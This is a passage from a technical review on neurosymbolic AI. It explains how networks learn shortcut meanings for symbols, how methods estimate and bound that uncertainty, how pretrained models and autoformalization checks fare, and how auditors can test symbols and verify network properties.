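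The two excellent digit results come from a version of the diffusion model that needs a compiled circuit of the rules. A version without the circuit, which produced the BDD-OIA result, had errors of 0.38 and 0.21 on the digit tasks. This version needs less computation, and the researchers also used it to find shortest paths on maps with 900 cells, where it was right 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the best earlier method. It is therefore not yet clear that one version can both give the best calibration and handle large problems. The method also needs either a compact circuit or an answer that divides into parts, such as the cells of a path. Van Krieken and colleagues found that its performance was sensitive to the weights of the different loss terms.

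### Calculating the doubt from the rules

If the rules already show which readings are interchangeable, there may be no need to train for doubt. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, take an ordinary trained network and average its output over all the one-to-one relabellings that leave every answer unchanged. If $G$ is the set of these relabellings, the new probability of a combination $c$ is

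$$\bar{p}(c \mid \text{image}) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} p(g^{-1}(c) \mid \text{image})$$

For the car with two symbols, there are six such relabellings, one for each way to rearrange the three scenes that require a stop. If the network reports a red light alone with certainty, averaging over the relabellings gives a probability of one third each to a red light alone, a pedestrian alone, and both together. The probability of "stop" remains 1, while that of "pedestrian" becomes two thirds.

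In their main test, the network saw one digit from 0 to 5, and the recorded answer revealed only whether it was 0, was 1 or 2, or was one of 3, 4 and 5. The table gives the calibration error for the digits that the answers could not settle:

| Method | Networks | Passes through the data | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 4 | 0.588 |
| Same network, averaged over relabellings | 1 | 4 | 0.013 |
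| Diffusion model | 1 | 4 | 0.049 |
| Diffusion model, longer training | 1 | 40 | 0.021 |
| BEARS | 5 | 20 | 0.102 |

The averaging method had a considerable advantage because it was given the exact set of interchangeable readings, whereas BEARS and the diffusion model had to learn them in training. The averaging method also covers only one-to-one relabellings. On MNIST-Half, where every shortcut merges digits, the only relabelling to average over would be the correct one, so the method would leave an overconfident network unchanged.

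Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf also show why a low calibration error doesn't prove shortcut awareness. On a version of exclusive-or, they trained a network with independent symbols using the loss that rewards equal probabilities. The network gave every symbol a probability of 0.5 on every image and got half the answers right, no better than guessing. Its calibration error was 0.016, close to the 0.013 of the averaging method, which got 97% of the answers right. Symbol calibration is therefore informative only alongside answer accuracy.

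### Agreement is not proof

The networks in an ensemble may all give a symbol the same wrong meaning. In the same exclusive-or task, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf built two ordinary ensembles of ten networks each. One had a calibration error of 0.589 and the other 0.005. The second error was low only because the networks in that ensemble happened to split evenly between the two readings of the bits.

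BEARS makes such luck less important, but the proof that an ensemble can reach the greatest possible uncertainty may require as many networks as there are relabellings that fit, which would be 27 for the car with two symbols. Five networks may agree because no other reading fits or because training didn't find one. They also share training images, so if none of those images shows a wheelchair user, all five may confidently leave wheelchair users out of "pedestrian".

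An unclear image can lower confidence, as can disagreement between the networks. The uncertainty of the averaged output is the sum of how far the networks differ from their average and how unsure each network is by itself. Contradictory but confident answers on clear images suggest misgrounding, while a blurred image that leaves every network unsure may have been misread. BEARS makes these cases somewhat harder to tell apart because its third term also rewards uncertainty within each network.

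### What doubt is good for

Shortcut awareness can prevent an accident without making the symbols usable. Suppose the ambulance reuses a shortcut-aware network that assigns "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 for both a lone pedestrian and a lone red light. If the ambulance stops whenever that probability exceeds 0.01, it will stop for the pedestrian, but it will also stop at every red light, which defeats the purpose of the emergency rule.

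The system needs new information to repair its symbols, and its doubt can help locate that information. The developer asks an annotator to label the cases where the symbols' probabilities are most evenly spread. For the car, these would be images with pedestrians or red lights, so the annotator would spend no time on green lights that the network already recognises.

Marconato and colleagues tested this on pictures of coloured shapes. They first trained DeepProbLog with ten labelled red squares, then requested labels for more objects. When BEARS chose the objects, accuracy on the symbols passed 90% after 50 requests. Choosing by DeepProbLog's own uncertainty worked no better than choosing at random. Both levelled off at around 75%, so the experiment doesn't show how many labels they would have needed to match BEARS. The pictures were also simple and synthetic, and far less varied than street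 scenes.

### Sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible values with a guarantee about how often the set contains the true one. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to neurosymbolic systems in a method called COCOCO.

The developer runs the trained network on a calibration set of images with labelled symbols. For each image, the score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true value, so a high score means that the truth came as a surprise. With 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. For a new image, the set contains every value whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, then

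$$P(\text{true value} \in \text{set}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate, here 0.1.

This holds even for misgrounded symbols, because people supplied the calibration labels. If the network confidently swaps pedestrians and red lights, the true values get high scores and the threshold rises until the sets include almost every value. Large sets are therefore a warning that the symbols are poor.

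COCOCO builds a set of possible answers and a set of possible symbol combinations, then uses the rules to check them against each other. It removes any combination that leads to no answer in the set, and any answer that no remaining combination supports. If each original set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer or combination at least 90% of the time, and the rules are correct and complete, each revised set is guaranteed to do so at least 80% of the time.

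On a chest X-ray task, DeepProbLog's single best guess had every symbol right in 47% of cases. The revised sets contained the true combination in 83% of cases, with an average of 2.9 combinations per set. On the even-odd sums, where DeepProbLog had learned a shortcut, the original sets contained all 100 pairs of digits. The rules reduced them to about 12 pairs, and 90% of these smaller sets contained the true pair. But because the original sets excluded nothing, the smaller sets contained every pair that adds up to a sum in the answer set, so the network's reading of the digits contributed no information beyond the sum.

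The main drawback is the need for labelled calibration data, for which Bortolotti and colleagues used a fifth of the test set. The labels for different symbols can come from different images, but the allowed error must then be divided among all the symbols. For 21 symbols and a joint target of 90%, each symbol's set would have to be right about 99.5% of the time, which makes the sets larger. A variant avoids this and lets the user limit the size of the sets, with a guarantee that holds on average. Running time rose by at most half in the experiments, but listing combinations becomes a bottleneck with as many symbols as in BDD-OIA.

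Incomplete rules weaken the guarantee. In one image-classification task, dogs and horses had the same listed attributes, as did cars and trucks, so even perfect symbols could not always determine the answer. The guarantee for the answers fell from 80% to 62%, although the measured figure was 89%. A change in the images can remove the guarantee, for example if the developer calibrates the car in summer and drives it in snow.

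The guarantee is also an average over all images, so it can hold even when the network always misses a rare danger. If only 5% of the calibration images contain a pedestrian, a network that never detects one can output the set "no pedestrian" every time. That set is right for 95% of images, which meets the 90% target.

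## Do pretrained vision and language models solve the problem?

Developers can now ask a vision-language model, pretrained on vast numbers of images and texts, whether an image shows a pedestrian, instead of teaching a network what a pedestrian looks like from "stop" and "go" labels. This makes a swap like the one in the car example very unlikely. It does less to prevent misreadings, and it gives the model no information about when the people who wrote the rules used a word in a special sense.

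### The case for prompting

The car's rule treats "pedestrian" and "red light" identically, but captions and descriptions use them differently, so a model that swapped the two words in pretraining would get nearly all of those texts wrong. Pretraining therefore works like symbol supervision spread over many tasks, and the model learns roughly the ordinary meaning of each word. Because the model never trains on the car's answers, the rule's ambiguity can't distort the model's symbols.

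*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) argues for prompting a model to extract the symbols and using an ordinary program to reason over them, without any training on the task. It compares this approach with Scallop and ISED, two systems that train a network through the program. The prompted models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old.

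| Task | Lead of the best trained system, in percentage points | Symbols correct where only the trained system was right |
|---|---|---|
| Adding five handwritten digits | +11 | – |
| Evaluating handwritten formulas | +25 | – |
| Working out family relations from a story | −39 | 0% |
| Naming a plant from a photograph of its leaf | +31 | 16% |
| Answering questions about a scene of simple objects | −15 | 14% |

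The trained systems did better on three of the five tasks, so Stein and colleagues' case for prompting relies more on two other findings than on accuracy alone. The gap narrowed as the prompted models got larger, and some of the trained systems' lead came from quirks of the data. In one sum, the last digit looks like a 1 but is labelled 2. Gemini read it as a 1, while Scallop read it as a 2, possibly because it had memorised that image. When the researchers added noise too faint to affect a human reader, accuracy on the handwritten formulas fell by 21 points for the trained system and by 6 for the prompted one.

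### Symbol hallucinations

The last column of the table concerns what Stein and colleagues call symbol hallucination, in which a trained network outputs symbols that don't appear to be in the input but lead to the right answer. The term covers both reasoning shortcuts and cases where the program is faulty and only wrong symbols can produce the right answer. In one of the family stories, Gemini extracted the correct relationships, but the program could not derive an answer from them. Scallop output a relationship that wasn't in the story, that Benjamin is Timothy's son, and got the answer right.

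The percentages cover only questions that Scallop answered correctly and Gemini did not. They show where Scallop's extra correct answers came from, but they don't measure how often Scallop hallucinates in general. A prompted model can also reach a right answer from wrong symbols by luck, but it isn't trained on the task, so it isn't rewarded for doing so.

If a rule depends on something the image doesn't show, no perception network can supply it, even one that understands the word better. The leaf program identifies a plant from the edge, shape and texture of its leaf. Human judges rejected Scallop's symbol for the edge 59% of the time and for the shape 60% of the time. On texture, they barely agreed with each other, probably because the photographs don't show it clearly enough.

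### Pretrained models as annotators

Some developers use a pretrained model only to label the symbols in training images, and then train a smaller network on those labels. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested whether such labels can replace those of human experts. They used concept bottleneck models with a learned final step on three datasets. The first has computer-generated pictures of simple objects, and the task is to detect whether a red pill shape is present. The second has photographs of celebrities, labelled with 39 attributes such as hair colour, from which the network predicts the person's recorded gender. The third has images of birds from 200 species, labelled with 112 attributes.

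The table compares networks trained on expert labels with networks that learned from two pretrained models, CLIP and Grounding DINO. The answer scores are F1 scores, and the symbol scores measure how well the network ranks images with an attribute above images without it. Both are out of 100.

| Dataset | Experts: answers | Experts: symbols | CLIP: answers | CLIP: symbols | Grounding DINO: answers | Grounding DINO: symbols |
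|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple objects | 99 | 99 | 96 | 31 | 52 | 24 |
| Celebrities | 95 | 75 | 99 | 41 | 98 | 32 |
| Birds | 69 | 91 | 68 | 25 | 60 | 79 |

On the celebrity photographs, both networks that learned from pretrained models gave better answers than the one trained by experts, but their symbols were much worse. Random guessing normally scores 50 on this symbol measure, so scores near 30 are oddly low. The differences between the columns are therefore more trustworthy than the scores themselves. The final step could also adapt to bad symbols. With a handwritten rule, which can't adapt, symbols this poor would probably cause more wrong answers and be easier to notice.

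The quality of the labels depended heavily on the images. Grounding DINO's labels had a precision of 97% and a recall of 90% for the birds, but a precision of only 18% for the simple objects. Debole and colleagues suspect that the computer-generated pictures were too unlike the images in the models' training data, since words for colours and shapes must have been common in that data.

The models in this study were small and are now dated, and Debole and colleagues expected larger ones to label better. Meanwhile, developers can combine a model's labels with experts' labels. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) reports that adding expert labels for a small part of the data made the symbols substantially more accurate than using a vision-language model's labels alone, and that accuracy kept rising as experts labelled more.

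### Knowing the word but not seeing the thing

A model can use a word correctly in text and still fail to apply it to a picture. Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Bongard in Wonderland* with 100 puzzles devised by the computer scientist Mikhail Bongard. Each puzzle has six simple diagrams on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to state the rule that separates them, such as triangles versus quadrilaterals. OpenAI's o1 solved 43, the most of any model tested, while the best of 20 human participants solved 68.

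In a second test, the researchers told the models what the two concepts were and asked which one applied to each diagram. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified all twelve diagrams correctly in only 30 of the puzzles. This standard is strict because a model with an independent 90% chance of classifying each diagram correctly would get all twelve right only 28% of the time. But the mistakes were systematic. When asked which way a spiral turned, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always answered "clockwise".

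In another puzzle, the models had to say on which side of a shape's cavity a small circle lay. Their answers consistently followed whether the circle was in the left or right half of the whole picture instead, so this looks like a misgrounding in a pretrained model, although no ambiguous rule caused it.

*Bongard-RWR+* (2025), which presents similar puzzles with real-world images, also found weaknesses with spatial and geometric concepts. The model InternVL2.5 did consistently well on size and shape but had trouble with some concepts involving contours, rotation and angles.

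### Humanity's First Exam

Models have improved a lot since then. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. On this measure the five models averaged 86%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The errors therefore cluster on certain questions, since independent errors at about 97% accuracy per answer would have given only about 60% over 16 answers.

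Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Longer reasoning did little to prevent them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of families it got entirely right from 55% to 97.5% in mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% in visual ones.

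These figures overstate the error rate on everyday images, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual people answered 91% of the original questions correctly. Results were less favourable on *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual questions that people can solve. The best of the eight models tested solved 65.6% of the questions within three tries.

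About half of the shortfall in Humanity's First Exam came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Asking the same model again would not reveal those errors, and asking a different model may not either. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, although the other three questions caused few errors.

Most of these errors look like misreadings, since a model that miscounts mugs can still recognize a mug. The errors matter for any system that needs many symbols at once, as the ViPlan experiments showed.

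### A valid proof from a mistranslated sentence

The input to the perception network can also be text. A language model translates sentences into logical formulas, which is called autoformalization, and a solver works out what follows from them. This adds a risk because the model may supply the rules as well as the facts.

Suppose a city's regulations contain the sentence "Only vehicles on an emergency call may cross a red light." It makes an emergency call a necessary condition for crossing:

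$$\forall x\,(\text{MayCross}(x) \rightarrow \text{OnCall}(x))$$

A language model that overlooks the force of "only" might reverse the implication:

$$\forall x\,(\text{OnCall}(x) \rightarrow \text{MayCross}(x))$$

Ambulance 7 is on a call, so the system adds the fact OnCall(ambulance 7) and uses the solver to check whether the ambulance may cross. The solver assumes that it may not and looks for a contradiction. With the reversed formula, it finds one immediately and reports a proof that ambulance 7 may cross. With the correct formula, it finds none, because the sentence leaves open whether a vehicle on a call must meet further conditions. If another regulation requires a working siren and this ambulance's siren is broken, the conclusion drawn from the reversed formula is false, even though the proof contains no error.

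The best current models would rarely get such a short sentence wrong, but a reversed rule does more damage than one misread image because the system stores the rule and applies it to every vehicle from then on.

### Checking the translation

*VeriTrans* (Liu and Srivastva, 2026) checks a translation by reversing it. A language model turns a requirement into a formula, and a second call to a language model turns the formula back into English. The program then measures how similar the wording of the two texts is. It rejects the translation if the similarity is below 75%, or if the formula fails structural checks, for example because it leaves out a symbol.

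They tested the method on 2,100 sets of requirements, where the solver had to decide whether all the conditions in a set could be true at the same time. The solver was right 94.5% of the time. The gate accepted 68% of the translations, and the solver was right on 94.2% of those, so the gate did not improve accuracy.

The gate looks more useful when judged by whether the formula was equivalent to the reference. That was true of 98% of translations with a similarity of at least 90%, but only 54% of those below 70%. The figures for all the similarity bands imply that about 84% of the formulas were equivalent, compared with 94.5% of verdicts that were right. A verdict has only two possible values, so a wrong formula can easily produce the right verdict. The errors also tended to be of the dangerous kind, as the system declared about 11% of the contradictory sets consistent.

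The reversed ambulance rule shows the method's weakness. Translated back, it reads "Vehicles on an emergency call may cross a red light", which differs from the original by one word. Liu and Srivastva state that their check does not test whether the sentence and the formula mean the same thing. They leave that question to human judgement, along with the translations the gate rejects. Some of those rejected translations may be correct.

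*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) compares the formula with an independent analysis of the sentence. A hand-built grammar of English produces the possible readings, fixed rules translate each one into logic, and a solver checks whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them. The program certifies the formula if it finds a match. It rejects the formula if it is malformed, or if the search was complete and no supported reading matched. It abstains if the grammar can't parse the sentence, the rules don't cover a construction, the search is too large or the solver runs out of time. It would therefore reject the reversed ambulance rule, or abstain if its rules don't cover the sentence.

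In a test with 1,000 correct formulas and 1,000 that each contained one deliberate error, FOL-Proof classified all 2,000 correctly. The best language-model judge accepted 99% of the correct formulas but rejected only half of the wrong ones. However, these judges had only about 4 to 7 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the strongest current models could do.

Clark and Katz also used FOL-Proof as a gate in front of a reasoning program. The system answered a question only if FOL-Proof had certified the translation of every premise and of the question itself. The table compares this with using the first translation that the program could run:

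| Benchmark | No check: all questions answered correctly | No check: accuracy when it answered | FOL-Proof: all questions answered correctly | FOL-Proof: accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 76.5% | 85.2% | 25.5% | 100% |
| RuleTaker | 85.3% | 88.4% | 70.2% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 51.1% | 98.6% | 56.7% | 100% |

Every answer the system gave was right, but it left three quarters of the ProofWriter questions unanswered. The benchmarks also use simple, controlled English, and each needed its own settings for turning the grammar's output into logic. The system would probably abstain much more often on contracts and regulations.

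FOL-Proof accepted 52 machine translations that differed from the reference, 42 on PrOntoQA and 10 on the researchers' own benchmark. Five of the ten came from sentences like "Some inspector checked every car", which may mean that one inspector checked them all or that each car had an inspector. The other five came from sentences like "Some driver is not insured", which FOL-Proof accepted as meaning that no driver is insured. Clark and Katz note that counting all these cases as ambiguous would raise the accuracy to 100%. That is reasonable for the inspector sentences, but reading "Some driver is not insured" as "No driver is insured" is a mistake.

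A person therefore still has to choose between the readings the grammar allows. FOL-Proof also checks only a sentence's logical structure. It matches the symbol "OnCall" to the words "on call" but can't determine which journeys the city counts as emergency calls.

### Agreement between translations

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. The service translates a company's policy documents into logical rules, then translates a chatbot's answer and checks it against those rules. Several language models translate the same text, and the service reports a finding only if enough of them agree. According to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckTranslationAmbiguousFinding*, when a text has more than one valid logical interpretation, the service returns the alternatives and up to two scenarios that show how they differ.

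AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. This figure is the best case for the whole check and doesn't measure how often a translation has the meaning its author intended.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that uses a solver to check whether different formalisations of a requirement are equivalent. If they keep differing, the requirement is probably ambiguous, and the solver can produce a concrete example of the difference, which a person can then resolve.

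Agreement is weaker evidence, because models that learned from similar texts can share an assumption. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, give an example from security policy: "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." Language models might take "authenticated" to require any of the following:

- a security certificate and a signed token that authorises payments
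- a certificate and an approved network address
- a certificate alone
- any valid credential, such as a password-like key

The last option is closest to ordinary usage. But if the service handles credit cards, the industry's security standard requires proof of authorisation for payments, and only the first option includes it. If ten translations all used the last option, they would agree with each other and still let unauthorised requests through.

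Acar and Goldweber, working at AWS, had experts judge 20 real security statements. In five cases, majority voting, which groups equivalent translations and chooses the largest group, produced a formula too weak to enforce what the statement required. The study tested majority voting in general, not Amazon's commercial service.

Their alternative orders the candidates from strict to loose. At each step, a language model decides whether the extra cases admitted by the next candidate would still satisfy the statement, and the search stops when the answer is no. Stopping too early leaves the rule stricter than necessary, but the rule can become unsafe if the model wrongly accepts the extra cases. The method chose a safe formula in all 20 cases, but with so few, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices among 152 further statements,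 and there may have been more because they inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged.

### Words with a local meaning

For common words and ordinary scenes, pretraining removes most of the misgrounding that comes from ambiguous rules. A system that starts from a good vision-language model is unlikely to use "pedestrian" to mean "red light". Pretraining helps less in specialised fields where the pretraining data contain few examples. Stein and colleagues recommend further training in those fields, but concede that it risks bringing back the old problems. Starting from the right meaning should still help, since early guesses tend to persist.

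Pretraining can't supply a meaning that exists only in one organisation's documents. Suppose a company grants parental leave if and only if an employee works full-time and has worked there for at least a year, and its handbook defines full-time as 30 hours a week or more. An employee of three years writes that she works 32 hours a week. If a model interprets "full-time" as about 40 hours, it sets the symbol for full-time to false, and the solver proves that she isn't entitled to leave. Several models would probably produce the same translation, and checking its logical structure wouldn't reveal the error.

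The developer can at least correct this in words, which takes far less work than labelling thousands of examples. In Amazon's service, each symbol has a written description, which AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls "the single most important factor in translation accuracy". But a model may not follow a definition that departs from normal usage. In 8% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, the model had either accepted a false premise or missed a detail the researchers had changed and answered the familiar version of the question.

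A developer can check whether the model follows the definition by testing it on cases where the local and ordinary meanings give different results. For the leave policy, these are employees who work between 30 and 40 hours. Someone who works 20 or 45 hours gets the same result under either meaning, so no number of such cases would reveal the error.

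## What can an auditor conclude from a system's symbolic reasoning?

Suppose an auditor finds the entry "red light, therefore stop" in the log of the car from the earlier examples. The stored image shows a pedestrian crossing a street with no traffic lights.

If the log is authentic, the auditor can conclude from the entry that the network set "red light" to true and that the reasoner applied the rule correctly to that value. The auditor can confirm the second point by rerunning the rule. The auditor can't conclude from the entry that there was a red light, or that the symbol is normally true when there is one and false when there isn't. The car was right to stop, so its driving record doesn't reveal a problem either.

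An auditor needs more than one entry to tell whether the network misread a single image or learned the wrong meaning for the symbol. With a map of the city's traffic signals, the auditor could find every entry that gives a red light as the reason on a street without signals. If nearly all the images behind those entries contain pedestrians, the symbol probably has the wrong meaning. This search takes little effort, but it can't find errors at junctions with signals.

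### Comparing the symbols with labelled images

Before testing the network, the auditor can check whether the task allows any shortcuts, using a counting program such as countrss or the constraint-based test by Takemura and colleagues. The car's rule allows 26 shortcuts, so the auditor has to find out whether the network learned one of them.

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 test images with labelled symbols: 700 show an empty road, 200 only a red light, 60 only a pedestrian, and 40 both. The table compares three networks. The first reports both symbols correctly, the second swaps them, and the third reports a red light when either is present and never reports a pedestrian. Each network follows its pattern on every image.

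| | Correct | Swapped | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Red light" right | 100% | 74% | 94% |
| "Pedestrian" right | 100% | 74% | 90% |
| Share of real pedestrians detected | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Collapse measure | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The merged network never detects a pedestrian, yet its "pedestrian" symbol is correct on 90% of images because most don't contain one. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor test of a symbol for anything rare.

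A confusion matrix gives more detail, with a row for each true kind of scene, a column for each reported kind, and the number of images in each cell. The swapped network would put all 60 images of a lone pedestrian in the column for a lone red light, while misreadings would usually be spread over several cells. The matrix has to cover combinations of symbols, because a matrix for "pedestrian" alone would show 200 false alarms but not that red lights caused them. For the 21 symbols of BDD-OIA, a full matrix would need about two million rows, so the auditor would compare a few symbols at a time.

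The collapse measure, which Bortolotti and colleagues included in rsbench, reduces the matrix to one number:

$$\text{collapse} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of possible combinations and $p$ is the number that the network ever reports. The merged network reports only two of the four, so its collapse is 0.5. The swapped network reports all four, so its collapse is 0, the same as the correct network's. Collapse also misses errors in real tests. On the task with coloured shapes, Logic Tensor Networks had a collapse of 0.00, although their F1 score for the symbols was only 35 out of 100.

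A few misreadings can also hide a merged symbol, because the formula counts a combination as used even if the network outputs it only once. If the merged network output a pedestrian for one empty road, its collapse would drop from 0.5 to 0.25. Conversely, a correct network appears to have collapsed when the test images lack some combinations, because it never outputs them, unless $m$ excludes those combinations.

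### Changing the scene, the symbols or the rules

If nearly every pedestrian in the test images is crossing at a red light, a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights will make few errors. The auditor can check for this confusion by comparing scenes that differ in only one respect, such as the same junction with and without a pedestrian, where only the network's "pedestrian" output should change. The auditor should repeat the comparison with the light on red, because a network may recognise a lone pedestrian and still misreport a scene that contains both.

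An auditor can use the SDD-OIA scene generator to vary what a scene contains and check how the network's symbols change. Such tests reveal swapped and merged symbols, but only for the things the auditor thinks to vary. If every rendered pedestrian is walking, the test provides no information about wheelchair users. The network may also respond differently to rendered scenes than to photographs.

An auditor can also test the rule by correcting symbols by hand. In the logged example, the auditor sets "red light" to its correct value, false, and runs the rule again. The answer changes to "go", which is wrong, so either another symbol or the rule must also be wrong. Setting "pedestrian" to true restores the correct answer, "stop", so the rule was fine.

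An auditor can set a system's symbols by hand and rerun its rules to see which symbols an answer depended on. If the answer is wrong even when every symbol is right, a rule is faulty. But because the auditor supplies the true values, the network's grounding doesn't affect the result. If a developer shows that a car stops when "pedestrian" is switched on, this demonstrates that the rule works, but not that the network can recognize a pedestrian.

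Testing the network under a new rule requires labels for the new answers but not for the symbols. Under the ambulance's emergency rule, to go unless there is a pedestrian, the swapped network would get 74% of the 1,000 images right and the merged one 90%. These figures match the accuracy of "pedestrian" because the emergency rule uses no other symbol. For the same reason, a network that detected every pedestrian but also reported a red light next to each one would score 100%. A lower score may come from misreadings that had no effect under the old rule, such as a pedestrian missed at a red light, so it doesn't prove misgrounding either.

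If the tests show that the network has simply swapped two symbols, the auditor can exchange their names. This also corrects old logs, so the earlier entry becomes "pedestrian, therefore stop". Renaming can't repair merged symbols, because "red light" in the merged network's log could refer to a light, a pedestrian or both, and the auditor can only tell which from the stored image. The auditor should choose the new names using one set of labelled images and test them on another, because with many symbols and few images, some set of names may fit by chance.

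### How many error-free cases are enough?

Suppose the network gets "pedestrian" right in 300 labelled cases out of 300. If its true error rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-r)^n$. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, used this to work out how common a side effect could be if no patient in a small trial had experienced it. For 95% confidence, they set the chance equal to 0.05, which gives the upper limit

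$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 cases the limit is 0.99%. A single error among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

Suppose a conclusion needs ten symbols, and each has passed a test like this. The chance that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of the ten error rates, whether or not the errors are independent. The upper limits on those rates add up to about 10%. Reducing that sum to 0.1% requires a limit of 0.01% for each symbol, which takes about 30,000 error-free cases per symbol.

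Even then, the auditor can't claim 95% confidence in the sum. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the ten is too low could be as high as 50%. If all ten must hold together with 95% confidence, each one needs 99.5% confidence:

| Error-free cases per symbol | Confidence in each limit | Limit for one symbol | Sum for ten symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 1% | 10% |
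| 300 | 99.5% | 1.75% | 17.5% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 53,000 | 99.5% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The auditor needs fewer labeled images if annotators can label all ten symbols in the same images. The auditor then counts an image as an error if any of its symbols is wrong, and about 3,000 error-free images are enough to show with 95% confidence that the combined error rate is at most 0.1%. Separate tests are necessary only when the labels for different symbols come from different images.

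A test that allows no errors is also hard to pass. A network with a true error rate of 0.01% would classify 30,000 cases without a mistake only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a network could misread no more than about one case in 285,000. The labels would have to be just as accurate, since annotators who mislabel one case in 1,000 would create about 30 apparent errors in 30,000.

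Like the guarantee in conformal prediction, these limits apply to the average error rate over all images. If 5% of images contain a pedestrian, a sample of 300 includes about 15 with pedestrians. A network that detects the pedestrians in all 15 could still be missing up to 18% of pedestrians in general. The auditor should test images with pedestrians as a separate group. If the network misses none in 300 of those, the limit falls to 1%. The images should also come from many different journeys, because 300 consecutive frames of one video are nearly the same case repeated.

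### Why a new environment voids the figures

The calculation assumes that the test cases come from the same source as the images the system will process in use. Suppose a network misreads 0.1% of daytime images and 20% of night-time images. It has a 74% chance of reading 300 daytime images without an error, in which case the auditor would correctly report that its daytime error rate is probably below 1%. That result gives no information about its night-time error rate, and neither would a test on 30,000 daytime images.

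A new camera, city or season can have the same effect. Retraining the network can too, because the new version may give a symbol a different meaning even if its answers are just as good.

Changing only the rules doesn't invalidate the test results for the symbols, which is a good reason to test symbols as well as answers. However, new rules can change what the vehicle encounters. An ambulance that drives through red lights will see cross traffic from positions where an ordinary car wouldn't normally be.

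### Proofs in which a network defines the property

Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for every possible input, including images that no one has tested. Nobody can define a stop sign in terms of pixels, so Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed using a second network, called the specification network, to define it. If $f$ is the network that drives the car and $g$ is a network trained to detect stop signs, the property is

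$$g(\text{image}) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(\text{image}) = \text{decelerate}$$

The verifier translates every neuron in both networks into a formula. It then uses a solver to search for an image that breaks the property, meaning one where $g$ detects a stop sign and $f$ doesn't slow down. If no such image exists, the property is proved. Otherwise, the solver returns the image as a counterexample.

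Xie and colleagues tested this on 2,200 tasks with handwritten digits and German traffic signs. In the simplest kind of task, the network had to recognise a digit or sign whenever the specification network did. The verifier proved this for all the traffic-sign networks. For the digit networks, it found counterexamples in every task except one, which ran out of time. The other two properties, which concerned confidence and agreement between two networks, failed in every case.

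The networks that classified the traffic-sign images were tiny, with three hidden layers of 12 neurons in the simplest tasks, and the images measured 16 by 16 pixels. The researchers suspect the proofs succeeded because of the low resolution. The property would also hold if the specification network never detected a sign, so a proof means little without evidence that this network detects real signs.

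For one of the properties, they also used an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, to restrict the search to realistic images. An image that it reproduces badly is probably unlike the training data. Without this restriction, the counterexamples for digits were often random noise, but the examples they show with it looked much more like digits, which makes them more useful for finding faults. However, the proof then also depends on which images the autoencoder reproduces well.

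The proof is only as reliable as the grounding of $g$. If neither network detects a stop sign partly hidden by a branch, the property holds even though the car doesn't stop. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the specification network on different data, preferably with a different design. For the ambulance with swapped symbols, a proof that used the ambulance's own "pedestrian" symbol would succeed. With an independent pedestrian detector, the solver should instead find an image in which the ambulance drives at someone.

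An auditor can combine such a proof with the statistics above. Suppose the verifier proves that a car brakes whenever $g$ detects a pedestrian, and tests show with 95% confidence that $g$ misses at most 1% of pedestrians. Then, with the same confidence, the car fails to brake for at most 1% of pedestrians in the same conditions. Testing the car's own network on the same images could give a similar figure, but one carefully tested specification network could be used to audit many cars. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply such networks.

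### Proofs that small changes don't matter

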